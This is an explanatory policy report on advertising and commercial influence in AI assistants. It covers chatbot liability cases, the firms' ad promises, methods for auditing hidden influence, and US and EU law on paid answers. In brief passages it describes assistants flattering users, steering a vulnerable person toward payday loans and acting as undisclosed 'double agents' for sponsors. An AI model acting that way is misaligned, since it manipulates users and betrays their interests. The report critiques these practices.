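Business customers give an AI firm a strong reason to reduce errors, because they can check replies against their own records and a wrong answer may lose them a client. They differ in how much caution they need. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. A firm that sells to both builders and students therefore gains from a model that can adjust how readily it guesses. Business customers bring in a large share of OpenAI's revenue, so they probably push it toward accuracy more than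 complaints from free users do. Free users benefit from that pressure only if the firm gives them the same models and checks.

### Liability for false answers

The best-known ruling concerns a business that used a chatbot, not the company that built it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer.

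In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one against the other. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The sum is small, and a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts. The conversation predated ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of program. Even so, the decision gives every firm that puts an assistant on its website a reason to ask its supplier how often the assistant is wrong.

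People who find false claims about themselves in AI answers have sued for defamation, with mixed results. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for the company because the journalist had not believed the claim, ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong, and Walters could not show any loss. The ruling gives some protection to firms that display warnings, which cost much less than making answers accurate.

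Other claimants had stronger facts or more leverage. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its assistant falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Two months later, he sued Google over false statements in its models' output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, also sued Google in 2025. AI Overviews had shown users a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If so, the company, unlike Walters, has readers who believed the claim and a loss it can measure.

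Defamation law protects the people and companies that an answer describes. A luggage maker may have a defamation claim if an assistant invents a safety recall, but a user who buys the wrong suitcase because of an invented guarantee does not.

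## Promises to keep answers free of advertising, and how they could be checked

A user who suspects that an assistant recommended a suitcase because the manufacturer paid can ask for a table of all the options, but she cannot see whether money influenced the original advice, so she has to rely on the AI company's promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity and Google have all made public statements about ads in their assistants, and some commit the company to much more than others.

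### What the firms have said

OpenAI published five principles on January 16, 2026, about three weeks before its first ads, in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Mission alignment: OpenAI sells ads to support its mission and make AI more accessible.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI always keeps them separate and clearly labelled.
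- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- Choice and control: users can turn off personalisation and delete the data used for ads, and OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

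Some of OpenAI's other assurances were temporary. Its ban on ads near sensitive topics applied "during our test", and OpenAI said it would expand as its safeguards matured. It also said from the start that it would add ad formats and ways to buy ads. Answer independence covers only ChatGPT's own answers, so it allows a Sponsored Agent, which represents a seller in a separate, labelled conversation.

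Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, rules out ads in Claude. It promises no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on replies, and no product placements that users did not ask for. In Anthropic's example, a user has trouble sleeping, and an assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one funded by ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic also objects to ads outside the reply, because they would give it a reason to prolong conversations when the most useful reply may be a short one.

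Anthropic has not ruled out changing its ad-free policy, but says it would be "transparent about our reasons" if it needed to. It also wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings. It says that users, not advertisers, should start these, but does not mention whether it might take a commission. If it did, it could earn more from some products than from others, even without showing ads.

Anthropic has so far kept the policy since its stock market listing in November 2026. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still ruled out ads in Claude, although advertisers were increasingly interested in its users. But only a few weeks have passed since the listing, and the company is under considerable financial pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put the company's commitments to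 buy computing at $895.4 billion. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, though revenue has been growing quickly. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects shareholders to watch whether the company can stop relying on new money from investors and suppliers.

Perplexity began testing ads in 2024 and stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, according to EMARKETER. In February 2026 its executives told the Financial Times they had no plans for more ads, as PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform* reported. One of them said ads had made users question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*. But Perplexity had also struggled to make money from AI search, and the executive it hired to run its ads left within nine months.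 It probably gave up little income, so we can learn little from its decision about what a firm would do if its ads were selling well.

Google's statements about Gemini are weaker. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis said only that there were no plans for ads. According to *Ads inside AI*, by the ad-blocking software maker Adblock Plus, Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, told investors in April that the company was concentrating on AI Mode, but that its ad formats "would transfer successfully to Gemini app". Gemini still had no ads when Adblock Plus compared the assistants in August.

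### Why critics doubt the promises

OpenAI has already changed its position on advertising once. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a "last resort" in 2024 but confirmed in January 2026 that they were coming, citing the cost of running AI systems, according to Storyboard18.

Events in the weeks before that announcement support both sides. On December 2, 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" and postponed advertising so that staff could work on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. OpenAI put quality ahead of ads when both needed staff, but it announced the ads just six weeks later. Later in December, The Information reported that employees had mocked up ads and discussed having the model prioritize sponsored content in relevant answers. The ad formats OpenAI announced in January did not include this prioritization.

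Zoë Hitzig, who had worked at OpenAI for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on February 9, 2026, the day the ad test began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Hitzig does not object to advertising itself, since models are expensive to run. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles, but thought the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override them later, as she believes happened at Facebook. She was particularly worried about manipulation because people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*.

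Anthropic similarly argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once they become part of revenue targets and product development. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and benefits from the comparison, but Google's search ads support its argument, since their labels became less distinct over many years.

OpenAI's monetisation leaders say they rank user trust above user value, advertiser value and revenue, according to Communicate Online's *As ads come to AI chatbots, OpenAI faces test of trust*. OpenAI also says it has several sources of income. Its income from sources other than advertising is a better safeguard than the ranking, because the company could lose that income if it lost users' trust.

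As an invented example, suppose that tilting answers towards advertisers would raise a firm's ad revenue by half but reduce its other revenue by 5%. If ads bring in 6% of the total, roughly their share at OpenAI after Cyber Monday, the firm would gain 3% of its revenue and lose 4.7%, so it would do better to keep its promise. If ads bring in 20%, it would gain 10% and lose 4%. With these numbers, breaking the promise becomes profitable once ads bring in more than about 9% of revenue.

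This protection works only if paying customers would leave over what happens to free users' answers. Subscribers on the more expensive plans and business customers see no ads, so they may not notice or care. Surveys give mixed evidence of how much the public cares. In an Ipsos survey cited by EMARKETER, 63% of American adults said ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. But when Adblock Plus's parent company asked 150 American adults an open question about ads in assistants, only 7% brought up trust in the answers, while 17% called the ads annoying or intrusive.

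### What would make a promise binding

A firm that has only published its principles can change them later. It could instead commit in its contracts to keeping answers independent of advertisers, with advance notice of any change and a refund for customers who object. A large business can negotiate such a clause, but free users have no payment to recover and usually have to accept terms that the firm can change.

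Governance can also limit what managers do. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to balance social benefit with profit, as The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC* explains. OpenAI's operating company took the same form in October 2025 and now sells ads, so the form does not by itself rule out advertising. A body that could veto changes and had no stake in ad revenue would be a stronger safeguard.

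Hitzig proposed either independent oversight with binding powers or a trust that controls users' data and has a legal duty to act in their interests, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI researcher quits, warns its unprecedented archive of human candor is dangerous*. Such a trust could stop a firm from using old conversations to target ads, but not necessarily from recommending a sponsor's suitcase to someone who had just asked about luggage.

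Regular outside audits would make a broken promise easier to discover, if the firm could not choose the questions or dismiss an auditor over the results. A law could add penalties without users having to negotiate for them. Contracts, vetoes and penalties work only if someone can tell whether money changed the answers.

### Measuring influence instead of looking for ads

In May 2026 Qiu and Mei proposed treating AI advertising as an intervention in how a model generates its answer, and not as the placement of an ad. They define commercial influence as

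chance that the assistant recommends the product with the intervention − chance without it

If an assistant recommends the hard suitcase to 40% of users when its maker pays and to 20% when nobody does, the influence is 20 percentage points. This works even if the reply contains nothing that looks like an ad. Qiu and Mei distinguish four kinds of influence, which become progressively harder to detect:

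| What the intervention changes | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The product named | The reply recommends a sponsor's suitcase | Search the text for products |
| The framing of the subject | A tired user reads about vitamin deficiencies instead of lifestyle changes, and supplement makers have paid | Compare with answers generated without the payment |
| What happens next | A travel agent program searches Expedia but not Booking.com | Trace the final choice back to that step |
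| The user's preferences | An assistant favours the same brand for months | Follow users over a long period |

An intervention is trustworthy only if it is ethically acceptable and outsiders can establish that it happened and estimate its effect. Users or auditors must also be able to discount, refuse or reverse that effect. A "Sponsored" label helps with the first kind of influence in the table, but the other three may not involve a particular sentence to label.

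The main difficulty is estimating the "chance without it". Models give different replies to the same question and already favour some brands for reasons unrelated to payment, so it is hard to say what a neutral answer would be. Qiu and Mei offer a way to organise research, not a finished auditing method. A firm that could measure its influence this precisely could also charge for it. Qiu and Mei's definition also applies to ad-free assistants, because sellers can influence the pages those assistants retrieve.

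### Asking the same questions before and after

Outsiders can approximate this comparison by putting the same questions to an assistant before and after a company starts advertising. Suppose ChatGPT names a luggage maker in 20% of replies before the company buys ads and in 26% afterwards. Over the same months, the figure for similar makers that never advertised rises from 20% to 24%, perhaps because OpenAI updated the model. Advertising might then explain the other 2 points of the luggage maker's 6-point rise.

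If each of the four percentages comes from 1,000 separate replies, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the 2 points could easily be due to chance. Auditors would need nearly 7,000 replies for each percentage to reduce the margin to 2 points. Even a clear rise could have another cause, since companies often start advertising when they launch a product, and the launch also brings reviews for the assistant to retrieve. Auditors who counted only names would also miss replies that still named a rival but no longer mentioned its better wheels.

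Auditors could also compare answers from free accounts, which carry ads, with answers from Plus accounts, which do not. But a firm may use different models for different plans, so any differences might not be due to the ads. If both plans used the same model and training had biased it, the comparison would not reveal the bias because it would affect both sets of answers.

OpenAI could run a much better test by putting the same questions to the same model with the ad system connected and disconnected. If the ad system is as separate from the answers as OpenAI says, the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. The test would not detect a bias already in the model.

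### Comparing advertisers with recommended brands

A quicker check is to count how many of the brands an assistant recommends also advertise on it. A large overlap proves little by itself, because famous brands buy many ads and also appear on many of the pages that assistants retrieve, so it helps to compare the result with an ad-free assistant such as Claude. Suppose 30% of the luggage brands ChatGPT recommends advertise on ChatGPT, as do 29% of those Claude recommends. Fame would then be the more likely explanation for the overlap. If Claude's figure were 15%, the gap would deserve investigation, although differences in the assistants' models and sources could also explain it.

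When Adblock Plus tried ChatGPT and Copilot in August 2026, the ads matched the user's question rather than the answer, and the answer sometimes recommended a competitor of the sponsor. This is consistent with the answers being independent of advertising. However, Adblock Plus ran only a small number of sessions, and a firm could favour sponsors in only some answers.

### Software that detects ads in text

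Researchers have also trained classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognise ads inside AI answers. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether these classifiers still work when advertisers change their style. They took 30,731 answers from four AI search products, used models to add ads to 13,996 of them, and trained seven classifiers on part of this collection.

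For the test, they had models write new ads that were overt or covert and appealed to either reason or emotion. A covert, rational ad might mention a suitcase's low weight as one useful fact among several. They also used newer models than the ones that had written the original ads. The table shows the share of 1,904 ads that each classifier found.

| Classifier | Familiar ads | Covert, rational ads by newer models |
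|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labelling each word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judging pairs of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support vector machine | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The best classifier labels each word as part of a product name, an advertiser's name, other advertising text or none of these. It can use the whole reply as context, which may explain why it worked so well on unfamiliar styles. The random forest and the support vector machine are light enough to run easily on a phone, but they missed about half or more of the covert ads. Covert ads were harder than overt ones for every classifier to detect, and rational ads were usually harder than emotional ones, perhaps because an emotional appeal needs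 more distinctive words.

Finding an ad is easier than removing it. The best classifier exactly marked only 69% of the product names, advertiser names and other advertising passages in covert, rational ads written by newer models. An ad blocker that relied on it would sometimes leave part of an ad behind or delete part of the answer.

False alarms also matter if hidden ads are rare. The best classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the ad-free answers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 real answers contained a hidden ad. The classifier would find about 99 of them but also flag about 200 ad-free answers, so about two out of three alarms would be false. Auditors could use it to choose answers for closer inspection, but not as proof that a firm had broken its promise.

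More fundamentally, a classifier reads only the text and has no information about payments. In these tests, models inserted each ad into a finished answer, which left an extra passage to detect. Heineking and colleagues have not yet tested answers written to favour an advertiser from the start, as they would be in some of the proposed auctions. If payment made an assistant leave out a complaint about the wheels, there would be no advertising text to detect. Ines Zelch, one of the researchers, told Adblock Plus that influence exerted over weeks or months without naming any product would be even harder to evaluate.

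### What ad blockers can count

Ordinary ad blockers use public lists of rules that identify ads by how they appear in a web page's code. Adblock Plus estimates that its two blockers hid 25 million ads on ChatGPT between April 30 and August 17, 2026. They hid about 2.8 million in the last week, compared with a weekly average of about 1.6 million over the whole period. The increase could reflect more ads, more people using the blockers on ChatGPT, or both.

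These counts give outsiders a rough measure of visible advertising without relying on OpenAI. They don't cover the text of the answers, because the blockers hide only the box below each reply. If OpenAI moved ads from the box into the text, the counts would fall even if the amount of advertising had grown.

### Access to prompts and training

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users cannot check for subtle favouritism without access to OpenAI's training data or fine-tuning methods. Most users could do little with that material, but an auditor could use it to look for favouritism.

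A firm's published system prompt may differ from the one it uses, so an auditor looking for an instruction to favour a sponsor would need to see all the text the model receives, including anything the ad system adds. Records of this text could show whether information about advertisers reaches the model that writes the answers, but not what that model learned in training.

OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for what is "most helpful to you" seems to rule out rewarding replies that lead to ad clicks. To check this, an auditor would need to ask the company which measures it uses to reward the model in training and to choose which version of its assistant to release. If ad clicks or ad revenue were among them, advertising could shape the answers even if the model never received any text from advertisers.

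## What the law requires of paid answers

A firm that secretly sells influence over its answers may break the law as well as its promises. American and European rules written for older kinds of advertising require firms to disclose many paid recommendations. The rules are less clear about slanted wording and barely cover flattery that nobody has paid for.

### Deception under American law

Congress has passed no statute specifically about advertising in AI answers. The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC explained in a 1983 policy statement how it decides whether something is deceptive:

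- A claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers.
- The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand it. If a firm targets a particular group, the FTC takes that group's point of view.
- The point must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people do or decide about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive anyone.

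Suppose an assistant recommends the $180 hard suitcase because its maker paid, and the user takes this for independent advice. She is mistaken about the reason for the recommendation, even if every statement about the suitcase is true. The FTC's (2016) policy statement on ads that look like other content applies the 1983 test to this kind of mistake. It covers only commercial speech, which broadly means speech that promotes a product or service.

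If OpenAI told users that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers but sold that influence anyway, the FTC could treat the promise as a deceptive claim, as it has often done with broken privacy promises. However, the FTC usually cannot fine a firm for a first violation of Section 5 alone. It typically seeks an order against the practice and can fine the firm for breaking that order.

### What the FTC has told search engines

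In 2002 FTC staff warned search engines that unlabelled paid results could deceive people. The warning came in a letter from Heather Hippsley of the FTC to Gary Ruskin of the campaign group Commercial Alert, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Many search engines followed the advice at first, but the FTC later saw compliance decline.

Engle (2013), who oversaw advertising practices at the agency, sent an updated letter to seven general search engines and 17 specialised ones for shopping, travel and local business. Under the letter, a result counts as advertising if payment even partly determines its inclusion or rank, because people expect unpaid results to depend on relevance. According to Benton, an American communications policy institute, the guidance also applies to future forms of search and mentions voice assistants.

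An assistant that names products in answer to a question closely fits this description. But the letters are staff guidance, so the FTC could not punish a firm just for ignoring them and would still have to prove deception.

In 2020 the FTC brought a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. It accused LendEDU of selling positions in rankings that the site described as objective. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. In 2023 Michael Atleson, an FTC staff attorney, wrote on the agency's blog that AI output should clearly separate paid material from the rest.

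### Inquiries and bills since 2025

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders are part of a study and are not accusations of lawbreaking. In February 2026 Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) wrote to the FTC about the risks of chatbots to older adults and people with disabilities.

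Six days after OpenAI announced its ads, Senator Edward Markey asked the heads of seven technology companies how they would protect chatbot users from manipulation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In his letter to OpenAI, Markey (2026) argued that ads in a personal conversation differ fundamentally from ads people see while browsing.

The bills that followed in Congress were mainly about children. Senator Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act in March (Senator Markey's office, 2026). In June, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which covers safety, privacy and parental controls (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

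State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills specifically about chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

Since May 2025, Utah law has required mental health chatbots to label any ad in a conversation and disclose any agreement with the advertiser. The chatbot's operator may not use what the user writes to choose an ad or decide whether to show one. Extending that restriction to all assistants would prohibit the way OpenAI matches ads to conversations.

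### Paid ranking in the European Union

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale. It applies to all traders that target consumers in the EU, wherever they are based (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An annex lists practices that are always illegal, so an authority does not have to show that they affected anyone's decision.

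Since May 2022 this blacklist has included showing search results without clearly disclosing ads or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses. Under this definition, an assistant that mentions one suitcase first, or mentions only one, is ranking suitcases.

A seller can pay for its ranking indirectly, by accepting a higher commission in return for a better position. An ordinary listing fee does not count as payment for ranking. OpenAI's original plan for Instant Checkout fell between the two, because paying the fee on sales could also improve a shop's position.

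### The Digital Services Act and the AI Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform must label each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for the ad, and explain the main reasons the user is seeing it. The platform may not target ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions, and it may not show minors ads based on profiling.

These rules apply to platforms that publish material supplied by their users, such as social networks and marketplaces. But on August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The platform rules do not clearly cover search engines, so the older directive gives authorities a firmer basis for requiring labels in ChatGPT.

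The designation still brings new duties from January 2027. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to include its ad system in an assessment of the risks its service creates and publish an archive of its ads. The archive must show who paid for each ad and when it ran. Auditors could then use those dates to compare ChatGPT's answers before and after a company starts advertising. Vetted researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI.

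ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people's use of ChatGPT does not look like search. The designation leaves it unclear how far the new duties cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Lawful advertising does not count as manipulation in itself, and buying the wrong suitcase is unlikely to count as significant harm. An assistant that steers someone who has gambled away their savings towards a payday loan,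 as most models did in one experiment, comes much closer to what the Act prohibits.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act. It would keep the directive's bans and apply directly in all 27 member states. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a firm up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, about OpenAI's run rate in November, the maximum would be $3 billion, as much as OpenAI's advertising run rate after Cyber Monday.

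The proposal would extend the DSA's limits on profiling to other traders, which would help close the gap for search engines. But the limit for minors would apply only if the trader knew with reasonable certainty that the user was a minor. The Commission's impact assessment also favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog could not find this ban in the proposal's article on advertising.

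Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final law entered into force.

### Four cases

The table applies the rules in force in December 2026 to four kinds of commercial influence.

| What the assistant does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a labelled ad under the answer | Clearly covered, and legal if users notice and understand the label | Clearly covered, and legal if the label is clear |
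| Names a sponsored product without a label | Clearly covered, and very likely deceptive | Clearly covered, and very likely illegal |
| Uses true but one-sided wording that a sponsor paid for | Clearly covered if the payment is hidden, arguable if a label discloses it | Clearly covered if the payment is hidden, arguable if a label discloses it |
| Flatters the user without payment from a third party | Mostly uncovered | Mostly uncovered, but arguable if it causes serious harm |

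A labelled ad raises few legal problems if the ad itself is honest. The legal position of the one-sentence introduction above ChatGPT's ads is less certain, because users may think it is part of the answer. A Sponsored Agent is even harder to judge, because a user may forget the label during a long conversation. Under Section 5, what the user reasonably believes when deciding to buy could matter more than the label they read at the start.

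A firm whose chatbot named a sponsored product without labelling it could argue that a conversational reply is not a "search result". In the United States this would make little difference, because Section 5 covers deception in any medium. In the EU it might keep the reply off the blacklist, but the directive also bans hiding a commercial purpose. To enforce that ban, the authority would have to show that the hidden payment was likely to affect people's decisions. It could cite the e-book experiment, in which some participants gave up their book once they learned which titles were sponsored. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission noted in its review of consumer law that people use chatbots to search for products, and called for openness about sponsored content in the replies.

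One-sided wording is the hardest case if the firm has disclosed the payment. The FTC lists incomplete information among the marketing practices that may raise concern. The EU directive covers factually correct statements whose overall presentation deceives people, and the omission of information the average consumer needs. "Ten-year guarantee" is therefore probably misleading if the guarantee excludes the wheels. But advertisers may praise their products, so both systems would probably allow a sponsor to pay for "light" instead of "thin". Whether the assistant may leave out buyers' complaints about the wheels would depend on how common and serious the complaints were.

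If the payment were secret, an authority trying to prove any of this would need the firm's contracts with advertisers and a record of the text the model received.

Rules about labels do not help with flattery that nobody has paid for. The FTC could act if a firm knew it had trained its assistant to agree with users but advertised it as objective. The agency could also call the flattery unfair, but it would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The unfairness argument is stronger for a chatbot that encourages someone's drug use than for one that praises a poor choice of suitcase.

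In the EU, the directive might apply if flattery led people to renew a subscription, and the AI Act might apply if flattery caused significant harm. The DSA may be more useful in practice, because it requires OpenAI to assess risks to users' physical and mental well-being. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add rules on addictive design, which might cover flattery that keeps people coming back.

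### Whether disclosure is enough

A label can make a paid recommendation legal, but in the e-book experiment, labels and a warning made little difference to what people chose. Labels are still worth requiring because they allow attentive users to discount the advice, and because a missing label is much easier to prove than a subtle bias.

Regulators could also demand better labels. They could require an assistant to state which products its operator had told it to promote, since showing people a chatbot's actual instructions roughly halved its influence in one experiment on political persuasion. They could also require firms to show that their labels work, for example that nine in ten users recognise an ad.

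Some European campaigners want the law to rely less on users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes parts of the Commission's proposal but argues that it leaves too much responsibility with users. BEUC, which represents consumer groups across Europe, proposes in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that firms be required to make their services fair by design and by default.

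### A duty of loyalty for shopping agents

A duty of loyalty would require an assistant to put the user's interests ahead of its operator's or a sponsor's. Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would move toward such a duty for agents that can conclude contracts, by having the user choose on first use whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none.

Suppose a shopper allows her AI agent to buy any suitable suitcase under $150 without asking. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a $120 soft case, the agent must disclose this and ask her first, whatever setting she has chosen. An agent with no conflict of interest could buy the case without asking. In Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), Barry Scannell and Laura Casey of the law firm William Fry call this a duty of loyalty and note that it would give subscription-funded agents an advantage over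 commission-funded ones.

The comparison with a duty of loyalty overstates the requirement, because the agent could still propose the worse suitcase if it disclosed the payment and the user agreed. She might get so many requests that she approved them without reading. Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück whose work the impact assessment cites, sees the disclosure as a way to stop AI agents becoming "double agents", according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. The disclosure would at least remove some of the convenience that makes a conflicted agent attractive.

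Article 26 also has large gaps. It covers software that can conclude contracts, so it would not cover an assistant that only recommends a suitcase and leaves the purchase to the user. It excludes financial services, which would include payday loans. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, consider it an open question whether the proposal protects people well enough when they use AI agents.

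### Bans and separation rules

Legislators could ban ads in conversations about subjects such as health or debt. OpenAI has already excluded some sensitive topics voluntarily, and a law would stop it from quietly changing the list, though the boundaries of those topics would be no clearer. A ban would also have to cover recommendations within answers, or firms might have a reason to move their advertising there.

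A separation rule would bar a firm from using advertisers' payments or information when it produces answers. European broadcasting law offers a precedent. It allows product placement in most television programmes but bans it from some types, including news and consumer affairs. An assistant that compares suitcases does much the same job as a consumer affairs programme.

This rule would make OpenAI's promise of answer independence a legal duty. To be effective, it would have to cover training and the choice of which model to release, as well as the text the model receives.

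### Objections

Any of these rules would cost firms money. Large companies can keep records and pay auditors more easily than a small shop that rents a model for its website, so lawmakers could limit the heavier duties to large providers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls 12 months a short time for online traders to redesign their sites and apps. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission estimates its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year. That figure covers many online practices and includes the value of lost time, so it is a poor measure of the benefit of regulating AI answers.

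Stricter rules could also reduce free access. Britain banned commissions on most retail investment advice at the end of 2012, which removed a conflict of interest. But clients then had to pay for advice openly, and a government review in 2016 found that mainly wealthier people could afford it. A complete ban on advertising in assistants could similarly leave free users with fewer or worse answers. Requiring firms to label ads and keep them separate from answers carries less of this risk because firms could still sell ads.

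In the United States, the First Amendment limits what legislators can do. Courts generally allow the government to require factual disclosures in advertising, but are much more suspicious of rules that dictate opinions. Some courts have treated search rankings as protected opinion. It is less clear how far the protection extends to AI output. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

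A law against flattery would be especially vulnerable to this objection, because officials would have to decide how much an assistant may agree with its users. A duty to recommend the best product could raise a similar problem when experts disagree about which is best. A separation rule would be easier to defend because it would restrict what a firm may sell to advertisers and leave the assistant free to recommend either suitcase.
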